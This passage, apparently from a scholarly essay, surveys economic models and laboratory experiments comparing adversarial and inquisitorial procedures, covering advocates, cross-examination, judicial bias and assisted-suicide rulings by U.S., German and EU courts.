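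He might offer one investigator a bonus whenever the law changes. A week's search on one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. A second week, spent on the other side, raises the chance only to 48%, because the new evidence may cancel the old. The bonus would have to be 12.5 weeks' pay to make the second week worthwhile, and the investigator would then earn an average of six weeks' pay for two weeks' work. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus of this kind would motivate the second search, since it would not raise the chance of a change.

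Now suppose the official hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if the decision goes her way. When both search, each has a 24% chance of winning outright, so a bonus of a little over four weeks' pay is enough to make each of them work. On average, the official spends two weeks' pay in total for two weeks' work.

The argument depends on the investigator caring only about money. Thibaut and Walker had in mind an inquisitor with no stake in the result, but such a person may also have no reason to work hard. If the official could pay for good evidence directly, or find someone who simply wanted to know the answer, he would have much less reason to hire partisans. Michael and colleagues chose to study debate instead of a neutral AI investigator for much the same reason.

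Beniers and colleagues add that advocates may stop searching too soon. Once one side has found its evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, so an advocate who is paid only for an outright win will give up. The official can pay for a draw as well, but then an advocate may collect the money without having done anything. It is cheaper to have the advocates search in turn and to set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. Governments do something like this with budgets when spending ministries argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

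How hard the parties search also depends on what they can afford. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) found that the adversarial procedure always reaches a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better overall, because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, spending depends mainly on individual wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

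### Exaggeration and cross-examination

Parties in real disputes can often stretch the evidence as well as hide it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a dispute about damages in which both sides know the true amount and the arbiter knows only what is typical. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating adds a cost equal to half the square of the distance between the claim and the truth. An expert witness, for example, may charge more the further he has to depart from the facts.

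Suppose the typical amount is 10 and testifying costs 2. If the true amount is between 8 and 12, testifying isn't worth the cost to either party, and the arbiter awards 10. Above 12 only the plaintiff testifies, and below 8 only the defendant does. The plaintiff always exaggerates a little, because a small distortion costs almost nothing, but never by more than 1. The arbiter knows this and corrects for it, so the exaggeration wastes money without deceiving her. When the plaintiff claims 14, she works out that the true amount is about 13.1 and awards that.

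This works only if the arbiter knows how much it costs each party to exaggerate. If the plaintiff has found an expert who will exaggerate for half the usual price, large claims will overstate the truth by almost 2. An arbiter who still subtracts only 1 will award about 1 too much.

Under Emons and Fluet's inquisitorial procedure, the arbiter announces in advance whether she will hear nobody, one party or both. If she hears both, she averages their claims, so each party gains less by exaggerating and exaggerates less. This procedure works better for an arbiter who cares either very little or a great deal about accuracy, because she can choose to avoid all the costs of testimony or to learn the truth every time. For an arbiter between these extremes, the adversarial procedure can be better, since the parties testify only when the truth is far from what she expects. In a later version, Emons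 and Fluet (2011) found that if exaggeration is expensive and testifying is otherwise cheap, the inquisitorial procedure is better however much the arbiter values accuracy. The arbiter still gets all her information from the parties, though, so the comparison has little bearing on a magistrate who investigates for herself.

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found that cross-examination on its own makes decisions worse, though lawyers usually expect it to expose a party who misleads the court. In their model, a plaintiff who has to prove his case looks for evidence, which consists of a suggestive piece and sometimes a second piece that settles the matter. If he finds both and the decisive piece is against him, he shows the court only the suggestive one. If the defendant hasn't found the decisive piece herself, her lawyer can question the plaintiff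 and try to persuade the judge that he is hiding evidence.

No line of questioning is perfect, so some honest plaintiffs will look evasive. The defendant's lawyer chooses questions that make the plaintiff fail as often as possible, up to the point where so many honest plaintiffs would fail that the judge would no longer hold a failure against them. At that point, a failed cross-examination leaves the judge thinking each side is equally likely to be right. The questioning therefore replaces some errors in the plaintiff's favour with an equal number in the defendant's favour.

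Cross-examination also leads both sides to put less effort into gathering evidence before the trial. The plaintiff is less likely to win with the evidence he gathers, and the defendant can rely on cross-examination instead. As a result, the judge ends up with less information than if cross-examination had not been allowed.

Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer questions him again after cross-examination, repairs much of the damage. If the defendant's lawyer asks questions that trip up too many honest people, further questioning will reveal this, so she asks narrower questions to begin with. Fluet and Lanzi prove that the judge then learns as much from the questioning as she would by doing it herself, impartially and with the same tools. But the plaintiff still investigates less than he would without any questioning, so the overall effect can be positive or negative. Fluet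 and Lanzi illustrate this with two sets of possible questions. In the second, it is easier to make a plaintiff look deceitful than honest.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Deceitful plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| First set, cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| First set, with redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
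| Second set, cross-examination only | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Second set, with redirect | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

A judge who could see all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time. Fluet and Lanzi chose the values behind these figures for illustration, not as estimates for any real court. But cross-examination alone ranks below no questioning throughout their model, even if the defendant's lawyer never suggests concealment when she knows there was none. Frankel's complaint that lawyers use the same tricks on truthful witnesses as on liars therefore applies most strongly where nobody can answer the cross-examiner.

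### A strong advocate against a weak one

None of this yet shows what a judge should do when one advocate is simply better than the other. A small example helps. Exactly one side in a dispute has a decisive argument, and each side is equally likely to be the one that has it. If the argument exists on her side, the strong advocate finds it 90% of the time and the weak advocate 50% of the time. The judge recognises it as soon as she hears it. In 100 such cases, on average:

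| Side with the decisive argument | Its advocate finds it | Its advocate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advocate's side | 45 | 5 |
| Weak advocate's side | 25 | 25 |

One of the advocates produces the decisive argument in 70 cases, and the judge gets all of those right. In the other 30, neither does. If the judge tosses a coin in those cases, she gets half of them wrong, which is 15% of all cases. But the strong advocate would probably have found the argument if it had been on the strong side, so when both are silent, the chance that it is on the weak side is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. A judge who knows about the gap in skill and rules for the weak side whenever both are silent errs in only 5% of all cases. A judge who is so impressed by the strong advocate that she rules for the strong side instead errs in 25%.

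The example also illustrates Shin's increasing returns. A neutral investigator who finds the argument 70% of the time, whichever side it is on, has the same average success as the two advocates. When he fails, he can only guess which side is right, so he too errs in 15% of cases. So does a judge who hears two advocates with success rates of 70% each. An unequal pair is better than an equal pair with the same average skill, provided the judge knows about the inequality and uses it.

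The judge doesn't need to know much about which advocate is stronger. If she identifies the stronger one three times out of four, and her mistakes are unrelated to the merits, she errs in 10% of cases. Any guess that is better than chance improves on tossing a coin. The result depends more on the assumption that each side is equally likely to have the decisive argument. If strong advocates can pick their cases, and their side has the decisive argument in more than five in six of them, silence is evidence for the stronger advocate's side rather than the weaker one's. Such selection also makes the effects of advocates hard to measure in real courts.

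The judge's correction also has drawbacks. All of her remaining errors go against people who had a good case and hired the strong advocate. The weak advocate has no reason to search, because she now wins whenever the strong one is silent. Every advocate has a reason to look less skilled than they are. The correction also complicates the swapped-sides test, which uses 50% as its benchmark, because the strong advocate wins 60% of the time before the coin-tossing judge and 45% before the judge who makes the fewest possible errors.

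Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, studied lawyers who are better than their clients at judging what a piece of evidence is worth. They found that this expertise does not affect the outcome if the lawyers disclose everything favourable, so in that case it does not have to be corrected for. The expertise can help the client if the lawyer can credibly advise him to hold back some favourable evidence, or if advice is costly.

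### When the sides agree on the facts

Now suppose the facts are no longer in dispute. Both sides accept that legalising assisted suicide would let 1,000 people a year avoid a kind of death they dread, and that two people a year would die under pressure who would otherwise have lived. They disagree only about how much one of those two deaths should count against one person's relief. If no other effects matter, the judge should uphold the ban when a death under pressure counts for more than 500 times as much as one person's relief, and strike it down when it counts for less than that.

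An advocate can still help here by disclosing a consideration that the judge had overlooked. Suppose 50 people a year kill themselves early because of the ban, while they are still able to do it without help. Both sides accept this figure too, but nobody had considered how it affected the case until the claimant's lawyer pointed it out. If the judge thinks an early suicide is roughly as bad as a death under pressure, she can conclude that the ban causes more such deaths than it prevents, and she no longer has to decide whether the right number is above or below 500.

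Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for hiring two partisans still holds in this setting, because it requires only that advocates gain from winning and that the judge sees the relevance of a point once somebody has made it. Milgrom and Roberts's result also holds, at least for the list of considerations, because the side that a consideration helps will want to mention it. The correction for unequal skill holds in a limited form. If the strong advocate has had plenty of time and has added nothing to the list, there is probably little left to add on her side.

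A lawyer can disclose a consideration without being able to establish its weight. The claimant's lawyer can say that a death under pressure counts 400 times as much as one person's relief, and the government's lawyer can say 600, but neither has a document that would prove either number. Milgrom and Roberts's result requires somebody who both wants the judge to know the truth and can show it to her, and in a dispute about weight nobody can show it.

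The arbiter's method of correcting for exaggeration also fails, because it relies on exaggeration becoming harder to defend as it gets further from the truth. Extreme claims about weight do meet some difficulty. A lawyer who says that one wrongful death outweighs a million people's relief will have trouble explaining why the state allows risky operations to relieve pain. That may rule out a million, but it does little to help the judge choose between 400 and 600.

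Silence about the weight carries no information either. In the original example, the strong advocate's silence mattered because she would probably have found the argument if it had existed. A lawyer can't search for a proof of the correct weight and fail to find one in the same sense, and in practice neither lawyer would be silent, since anyone can assert a number. The figure of 83% has no equivalent here, and a judge who ruled for the weaker advocate anyway would just be giving her an advantage. The court can still use a burden of proof, as it does when it requires the state to justify restricting a right. But the reason for the burden is now that one kind of mistake is worse than the other, which is itself a judgment of value, rather than that one side was more likely to have found the evidence.

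The judge may also fail to recognise a decisive argument. If, with the original numbers, she recognises only 60% of the decisive arguments that reach her and treats the rest as if they had not been made, she has 58 unclear cases in 100 instead of 30. The weak side is right in 35 of them, or about 60%. If she rules for the weak side in every unclear case, she makes 23 errors in 100 cases, compared with 29 if she tosses a coin, so knowing about the skill gap helps her much less than before.

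The judge does worse if skill also helps an advocate make a poor argument look decisive. The weak advocate misses her argument in 25 of the original 100 cases. If the strong advocate does this in 10 of those, a judge who favours the weak side only when both are silent will make 15 errors, as many as the coin-tosser made when every judge could tell a good argument from a bad one. Errors can be counted here only because each case in the example has a known right answer, which a case lacks if neither side's argument is decisive.

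Cross-examination is harder to apply to questions of value. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, it tests whether a party has concealed evidence, but a lawyer who says that autonomy outweighs protection has not concealed anything. A moral objection she had no chance to answer would probably mislead the judge, much as cross-examination can when an honest party fails it. Fluet and Lanzi's judge knows how often that happens, but nobody has a comparable error rate for moral objections.

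Another argument for advocates is that they help keep the judge honest. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, considered a judge whose preferences are hidden. In this model, a neutral investigator is the better source of information if strict rules bind the judge. If the judge has wide discretion, the parties should gather the evidence, even though they will manipulate it, because their conflicting interests provide a check on abusive decisions. Iossa and Palumbo, in *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, similarly found that judges behave less opportunistically when the parties provide the information, since the loser is then better placed to appeal.

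Judges have wide discretion when they weigh competing interests, so this argument seems well suited to questions of value. It works better for which considerations the judge takes into account than for how much weight she gives them. On appeal, the claimant could easily show that the judge had ignored the 50 early suicides. If she had instead discussed them, decided that they mattered very little and settled on 600 because she disliked the claimant, he would find it much harder to show that she had done anything wrong.

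## Laboratory experiments on procedure, advocates and judges

In economists' models, judges draw the right inference from silence and advocates work only as hard as their pay makes worthwhile, but real people may do neither. Experimenters have been testing this since the early 1970s, when Thibaut and Walker began a series of studies at the University of North Carolina. They first tested Fuller's claim that having two advocates keeps a judge from settling on a familiar label too soon.

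### A judge who expects guilt

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and their student E. Allan Lind asked college students to judge a man who had used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern. The students heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that he had acted lawfully and half that he had not. Half of the students first heard a series of similar cases in which most of the accused had broken the law, so that they would expect this man to be guilty too.

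The experimenters then varied who announced the facts. In the adversarial version, one person at a table marked "prosecution" read out the 25 damaging statements, and another at a table marked "defense" read out the 25 helpful ones. In the inquisitorial version, a single person read out all 50, still sorted into two groups.

Students with no expectation decided much the same way under both versions. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements.

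Fuller would have predicted this, though perhaps for a different reason. In *Book Review*, Diamond and Zeisel assess the book that Thibaut and Walker based on these studies. They suggest that judges discount what they hear from someone they know to be partisan and are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. If that is right, the advocates helped because the students distrusted them, and it is less clear that anyone understood the case better.

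Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, argued that the experimenters had not tested what they promised to. Nobody presented evidence in the usual sense, because the students apparently had to accept all 50 statements as true and decide only whether the force was lawful. That is closer to hearing closing arguments, which continental courts also take from both sides. The judges only listened in both versions, although an inquisitorial hearing is one in which the judge asks the questions. And since nobody had established whether the force really was lawful, the students who followed their expectation may have been right.

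Damaska proposed a better test of fact-finding. Experimenters would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and list every fact that a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film and then testify, either to a judge who questioned them herself or to a passive judge who heard opposing lawyers examine them. The experimenters could then check each judge's findings against the film. They could also plant a false witness to see how much he misled the judge under each procedure.

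His objections are serious if the aim is to compare ways of finding facts, but they make the 1972 experiment more relevant to questions of value. The students agreed on the facts and had to decide, among other things, how much force a reasonable person would have thought necessary. That is partly a value judgment, and there was no correct answer to check it against. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that, on such questions, hearing each side from a different person weakens a judge's starting assumption.

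It is hard to say how far this extends to a rights case. The students had held their assumption for only a few minutes, and it concerned how often such men are guilty, whereas a judge may have held her views on suicide for decades. The case was also perfectly balanced. Damaska compares it to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and needs a push before it can move. When the arguments are that even, a slight expectation may be enough to decide the case, but it might matter much less if one side were clearly stronger. Even with two advocates, the students were more influenced by whichever side they heard last. Carro and colleagues later found effects of speaking order in AI debates as well.

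### What advocates look for and what they pass on

A year later, in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the advocates instead of the judge. They recruited 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case. In the case, two old friends, Adams and Zemp, have started gambling heavily together and meet in a tavern to talk about it. Zemp knocks Adams down and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

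The students first investigated by buying facts from the experimenter with points. Each new fact required more points than the last, and the students believed that their remaining points would affect their pay. They then chose which of their facts to pass on to the judge.

Half of the students were partisans who represented Adams or Zemp and understood that they would earn more if their client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured a given side.

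Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the evidence was going against them, buying about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. When at least half of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ reliably. The neutral students were spending their own points and could gain nothing from the verdict, yet in most conditions an instruction to be helpful was enough to make them search as hard as the partisans. This fits poorly with Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that partisans are cheaper to motivate than a neutral investigator.

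Once they had the facts, the neutral students passed on almost exactly the mix they had found, while the partisans left out nearly everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from each pair. The table gives the share of facts favouring one party, among those the pair found and among those they presented. In the mixed pairs, that party is the one with the partisan lawyer.

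| Pair of lawyers | 25% of facts found | 50% of facts found | 75% of facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | about 25% | about 50% | about 75% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two partisan | 36% | about 50% | 64% |

When the evidence was even, the biases of two partisan advocates cancelled out. When it was uneven, they made the case look closer than it was, because the advocate with the weaker case had searched harder and presented whatever helped. A partisan facing a neutral lawyer skewed the evidence towards his own client every time, so making only one of the two advocates fair-minded may bias the evidence towards the other's side.

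The pull towards the underdog can make the judge more or less accurate, depending on how typical the early finds were. If 25% of the facts found so far favour Adams, two neutral lawyers would report 25%, whatever the full evidence is. Two partisans would move the judge 11 percentage points towards Adams, which brings her closer to the truth if the full evidence is even, but takes her further from it if the full evidence is three to one against him.

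Something similar could happen with moral considerations. The side with the less familiar position has more reason to keep looking for new arguments, and the first considerations that come to mind may well be unrepresentative. But there is no full set of moral considerations to check against, so nobody could tell whether the extra effort had made the judge's view more accurate or less. The experiment also gives little reason to hope that opposing advocates will produce a longer list, since the pairs presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between the procedures.

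There are several reasons to be careful with these results. The students worked alone in cubicles, and Lind and colleagues paired them afterwards, with five to ten pairs in each comparison. Diamond and Zeisel add that each student had only one case to win or lose. A busy public defender with an unpromising case might seek a plea bargain and spend the time on another client, which would reverse the main finding.

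Partisans passed on slightly more facts damaging to their own side when they expected a partisan opponent than when they expected a neutral one. Lind and colleagues thought that eager students had mistaken bad facts for good ones. Diamond and Zeisel point out that the students may instead have expected the opponent to reveal those facts anyway and chosen to disclose them first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about his criminal record. If so, expecting a partisan opponent makes an advocate a little more candid.

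Their main objection applies to the whole series. They argue that European courts are basically adversarial too. Lawyers on both sides suggest the evidence, the judge asks most of the questions, and the lawyers may then ask more. The inquisitorial procedures in the laboratory were sometimes only "parodies of the real world", and outperforming a parody is weak evidence about which real system is better, especially if the best arrangement is somewhere between the two.

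### Hidden facts and silent parties

Economists later designed experiments in which one party deserved to win, so they could count correct decisions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek gave one participant, "Mr. Wrong", information that would discredit his claim against "Mr. Right". A referee decided how to divide the money at stake. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties developed and presented all the facts while the referee kept quiet until the end. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee ran the whole inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

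Neither procedure was better overall. When only Mr. Wrong knew about the damaging information, referees who ran the inquiry themselves uncovered it more often and decided more accurately. When Mr. Right had a clue about what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better, probably because an opponent asks better questions than a referee only if he knows roughly where to look.

This supports Frankel's complaint about lawyers who hold back documents that the other side has never heard of. On the moral half of a case, an opponent can think of the arguments without help, which makes her more like the Mr. Right who has a clue, so advocates may do better there. But this is an analogy, because the referees in this experiment were looking for a fact and could recognise it when they saw it.

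Shin's model predicts that adversarial referees will have the advantage when the damaging information never comes out, because they can hold the better-informed party's silence against it. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested this on cases where nobody had revealed the decisive fact, and found that the referees did not reason as Shin supposed. According to the journal version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases.

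The finding also matters when one advocate is more skilled than the other, because a judge who corrects for that gap relies on the same inference from silence. If referees in a simple game with money at stake don't draw this inference unprompted, judges in a complicated case may not either, and someone may have to instruct them to.

Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money equally. When one party plainly deserves all of it, an equal split gives half the money to the wrong party. In a dispute about values, a split might be a sensible compromise, such as a narrow exemption from a ban on assisted suicide, or the referee might have chosen it only because two confident speakers left them confused. An experimenter could not tell which from the verdict alone.

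In *Nothing but the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) report a result more favourable to competition. They found that setting two expert witnesses against each other led the experts to tell the truth and improved the jurors' decisions. Here too, there was a correct answer and the experts knew it.

### What people expect from each procedure

Other experiments, many of them run by Thibaut and Walker's group, tested whether people accept the procedure. According to Diamond and Zeisel's summary, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure when offered a choice, which is striking for France and Germany because their own courts are not adversarial.

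*Procedure*, by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some students knew that the evidence favoured them, others knew that it was against them, and the rest did not know which side they would be on. All three groups liked the adversarial procedure best. But students with strong evidence were keener than the others on having an investigator, and those who did not know their position preferred procedures that they thought would help the disadvantaged side. Their belief about which procedures help that side agrees with what Lind and colleagues found in the law students' presentations.

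LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, tested which feature of a trial procedure people liked. He put 99 male undergraduates, all of whom believed they were innocent, through one of four kinds of mock trial while 124 other students watched. The trials had a single investigator, two investigators, two lawyers assigned to the sides, or two lawyers chosen by the parties. The accused were significantly more satisfied than with the single investigator only when each side had a lawyer it had chosen. For the observers, only having two investigators or lawyers instead of one made a significant difference.

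Most people affected by a constitutional ruling are in the observers' position. If the result holds outside a psychology course, they may be reassured by seeing two people argue, even if neither represents them. That would make the arrangement easier to defend in public, but it would also make public approval a poor check on whether anyone has been left out.

In the first study in Sevier's *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (2014), participants thought the adversarial system was better at producing justice than at finding the truth, and worse at finding the truth than the inquisitorial system. They thought the inquisitorial system was better at finding the truth than at producing justice. Thibaut and Walker's theory had divided the two procedures in roughly the same way.

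In Sevier's second study, litigants' opinions of how well the adversarial system produced truth and justice depended heavily on the outcome of the case, while their opinions of the inquisitorial system did not. So although people associate advocates with justice, losing may damage their faith in an adversarial hearing more than in an inquiry. Advocates may therefore do less than hoped to reconcile the losers to a ruling on assisted suicide.

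In three further experiments, published in 2020, Sevier asked what people think different disputes are for. Participants saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly about truth. They saw disputes that depend on comparing someone's conduct with other people's, such as whether a driver was as careful as a reasonable person would be, as mainly about justice. Within a single trial, they connected the decision about liability with truth and the decision about punishment with a just allocation. They were also more willing to accept a court's authority when it used an inquiry for disputes about truth and advocates for disputes about justice.

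On this evidence, the public would probably accept something like Thibaut and Walker's two-stage procedure for mixed disputes, though Sevier measured legitimacy, not how well judges weigh values.

The preference may not be universal either. In *Perceptions of fairness in the justice system*, Anderson and Otto (2003) found that American and Dutch participants differed in their preferences. People may simply think the procedure they grew up with is fair. If so, the earlier agreement among students in four countries needs another explanation. The students may have been reacting to the experimenters' short descriptions of idealised procedures, and hardly thinking of their own courts.

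### Advocates who come to believe their side

A good judge makes some allowance for advocates being paid to sound convinced. This is harder when the advocate really is convinced, and there is strong evidence that people come to believe the side they are assigned.

Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied a moot court, a competition in which law students argue an invented appeal. The organisers assigned sides at random, so students should on average have thought their own side no stronger than the other. But they overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had to represent. The more overconfident students also tended to perform worse as advocates.

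Moot courts are useful evidence here because the students argue about law, with the facts already settled. Spamann (2024) notes that Eigen and Listokin distinguish advocates from parties, whose roles may affect their thinking differently. Unlike parties, who have something to lose, the moot court students were only carrying out an assignment. Spamann also describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues (2008) that falls between the two. Participants investigated the facts of a university disciplinary case on behalf of one side, which combined an investigator's duties with an advocate's loyalties.

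Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested whether people can resist the effect if they try. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* reports ten experiments with 3,104 participants. Giving people an incentive to argue for someone was enough to change their beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. The shift appeared even when the experimenters paid participants to form accurate beliefs. It also appeared in practising lawyers, who are taught that they can argue for a client without being taken in.

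These beliefs were partly moral, so the effect isn't limited to estimates of fact. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on American legal procedure, describes the distortion as affecting both how legal actors interpret the evidence and how they judge the case overall.

The results count against Frankel's plan to make lawyers disclose evidence that hurts their own clients. A lawyer can hand over a document that plainly damages her case, but she will find it harder to volunteer the best moral argument against her position if taking the job has already made that argument look weak to her. The judge therefore needs an opposing advocate to make it. The results also give the judge a reason to ignore how sincere the advocates sound, since two people assigned opposite sides by lot may both believe what they argue.

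### What sways real judges

Students have done most of the judging in the procedure experiments, but Spamann and several colleagues have recruited real judges to decide realistic cases under controlled conditions.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 U.S. federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from an international tribunal. The judges read briefs from both sides on one question of law: whether someone who helps an army that commits crimes is guilty only if he directed his help specifically at those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied whether an earlier decision, which was not strictly binding, favoured the defendant, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no legal relevance.

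Law professors who read about the design predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's personal characteristics, but the precedent had no detectable effect and the characteristics did. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention his characteristics. This makes judges' reasons a less reliable way to check how they weighed competing values, because a judge moved by sympathy may sincerely explain her decision in terms of principle.

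But the experiment was small. With 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the true difference must be around 45 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Precedent could therefore have had a moderate effect that the experiment was unlikely to detect.

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Judges in the Lab*, with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. This time a computer recorded which documents each judge opened, and the experimenters also varied a suggested prison sentence to see whether it acted as an anchor. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which they estimated to be smaller than those of the anchor and of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics. Judges in different countries used the documents differently and wrote different kinds of reasons, but these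 differences did not correspond to the divide between common law and civil law countries.

The experiment tested whether judges from the two traditions think differently about the same file, and it suggests that they mostly don't. It did not compare adversarial and inquisitorial systems, because all 299 judges worked under one procedure. They read the same kinds of documents alone at a computer, including a brief from each side, so a French judge could not call a witness and an Indian judge could not watch two lawyers argue. Given this result, if adversarial and inquisitorial courts do reach different answers, the cause is more likely to lie in what reaches the judge than in how she was trained.

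In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a more ordinary dispute, giving 61 federal judges 50 minutes with the materials in a car accident case. They varied what the law required, whether it was a strict rule or a flexible standard, and which party deserved more sympathy. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that rules bound judges more tightly than standards. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, unlike in the war crimes case. But a study of this kind with 61 judges will often miss a difference of less than about 35 percentage points, so the two results on sympathy may not conflict.

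Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* They gave short problems about the meaning of a statute to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. The containers were for immigrants crossing the border illegally in one version and for workers building a border fence in the other. The change should make no legal difference, but it gives people with strong views on immigration a reason to want a particular answer.

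Members of the public tended to read the law in the way that suited their cultural values, and law students did so only slightly less. Judges and lawyers did not. The judges had the same kinds of values as everyone else, and were just as divided as the public when Kahan and colleagues asked them about climate change or legalising marijuana. Their training and experience seemed to protect them from this bias only while they were doing legal work.

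For a rights case, the main question is which of these activities weighing interests resembles. If deciding how much risk to vulnerable people is tolerable is like reading a littering statute, experienced judges should be able to keep their politics out of it. If it is more like answering a survey question about marijuana, they may be as partisan as anybody else. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Spamann cites experiments by Braman and Nelson and by Furgeson and colleagues that found political bias in how law clerks, law students and undergraduates perceived legal arguments, and he notes that the disputes concerned salient political questions. However, none of those people were judges, and Kahan's law students were biased even on statutes.

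Kahan and colleagues gave their judges no advocates, so the study can't show whether good argument would have moved the public toward the judges or the judges toward the public.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

The economists' experiments on procedure use questions with known correct answers, and the experiments with real judges use only one procedure. No published experiment appears to have given human judges the same moral or constitutional question under adversarial and inquisitorial procedures and compared their decisions. The 1972 tavern case comes closest, because the students had to evaluate agreed facts, but its judges were passive in both versions.

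Much of the design for such an experiment already exists in separate pieces. The questions could come from real rights cases that divided an appeal court, with the facts agreed in advance so that only the weighing of values is in dispute. Several weeks before the hearing, the judges would say which way they leaned on each question and how strongly. Their own convictions would then take the place of the expectation implanted in the 1972 experiment.

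The experimenters would then vary the presenters and the judge's role separately. Either two partisan lawyers or one neutral lawyer would present the considerations, and the judge would either listen in silence or lead the questioning with a file in front of her. Thibaut and colleagues changed only the number of presenters, and Damaska complained that they had left out the active judge. By testing all four combinations, the experimenters could tell which of the two changes matters. Partisan lawyers facing an active judge would also reasonably approximate a modern European court, which would answer Diamond and Zeisel's complaint about parodies.

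The experimenters could score the hearings without deciding who was right. Before each hearing, independent lawyers from both sides of the dispute would list the considerations they thought relevant. Afterwards, the judge would have to state as many of these as she could in terms their proponents would accept. The experimenters would also measure how well her earlier leaning predicted her verdict. A weak connection would show that the hearing had influenced her, but not that it had done so for good reasons. To test that, they could replace one side's best argument with a poor one for some judges and see whether the verdicts changed. They could also ask every judge to reconsider the case three months later, with the material from all four hearings.

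When there are two partisans, a strong and a weak lawyer would argue each case twice, before different judges, and switch sides the second time. Suppose the strong lawyer wins 65% of the time before silent judges, and the experimenters want to test whether active judges reduce this to 55%. They would need about 370 verdicts from each kind of judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If each judge decided four cases and her verdicts were roughly independent, that would take about 186 judges in total. Spamann and colleagues recruited more than that across seven countries, but they asked judges for less than an hour of their time each.

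## Rights cases in adversarial and inquisitorial courts

Nobody has compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures on the same moral question in a laboratory, but courts from both traditions have ruled on laws against assisted suicide. Their judgments record who supplied the evidence, which considerations the judges discussed and what they decided.

### How three courts build a case

In the U.S. Supreme Court, each side files a written brief and normally gets half an hour to argue in person, much of it spent answering the justices' questions. Outsiders can add amicus briefs, and in famous cases dozens do. The justices hear no witnesses. They rely mainly on facts the parties established in the lower courts, but they also read the amicus briefs' studies and statistics, which nobody has tested by cross-examination.

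The statute that governs Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires the court to take whatever evidence it needs to establish the truth. One of the eight judges on the panel, the reporting judge, takes charge of the case. With a small staff, she studies the file, the earlier rulings and the scholarship, and writes a long memorandum that proposes and justifies a decision. The other seven judges can object to her account of the case, but they start their deliberations from it, and she then usually drafts the judgment. Fuller's worry about judges who settle too early on a familiar label seems to apply to her directly.

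The German court also decides whom to ask for information. In the assisted suicide case, it invited statements from parliament, the federal and state governments, and professional, religious and other associations. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020) lists 13 associations that replied and seven that did not. Ten of the 13 supported the ban, including the main churches, the Central Council of Jews, and organisations of doctors, nurses and palliative care specialists. Only the lawyers' association and two humanist groups opposed it. The judges struck the ban down anyway, so they evidently did not decide the case by how many associations were on each side.

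The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, mostly answers questions about EU law that national courts send it. The parties to the national case, the member states and the European Commission can all submit arguments, and here too a reporting judge prepares the case. In cases that raise a new point of law, one of the court's eleven Advocates General also gives an opinion. She belongs to the court but has no vote, and the EU treaties require her to be impartial and independent. After reading the same file as the judges, she publishes a full argument for the answer she thinks correct. Her argument may include points that no party raised, and the parties have no right to reply to it.

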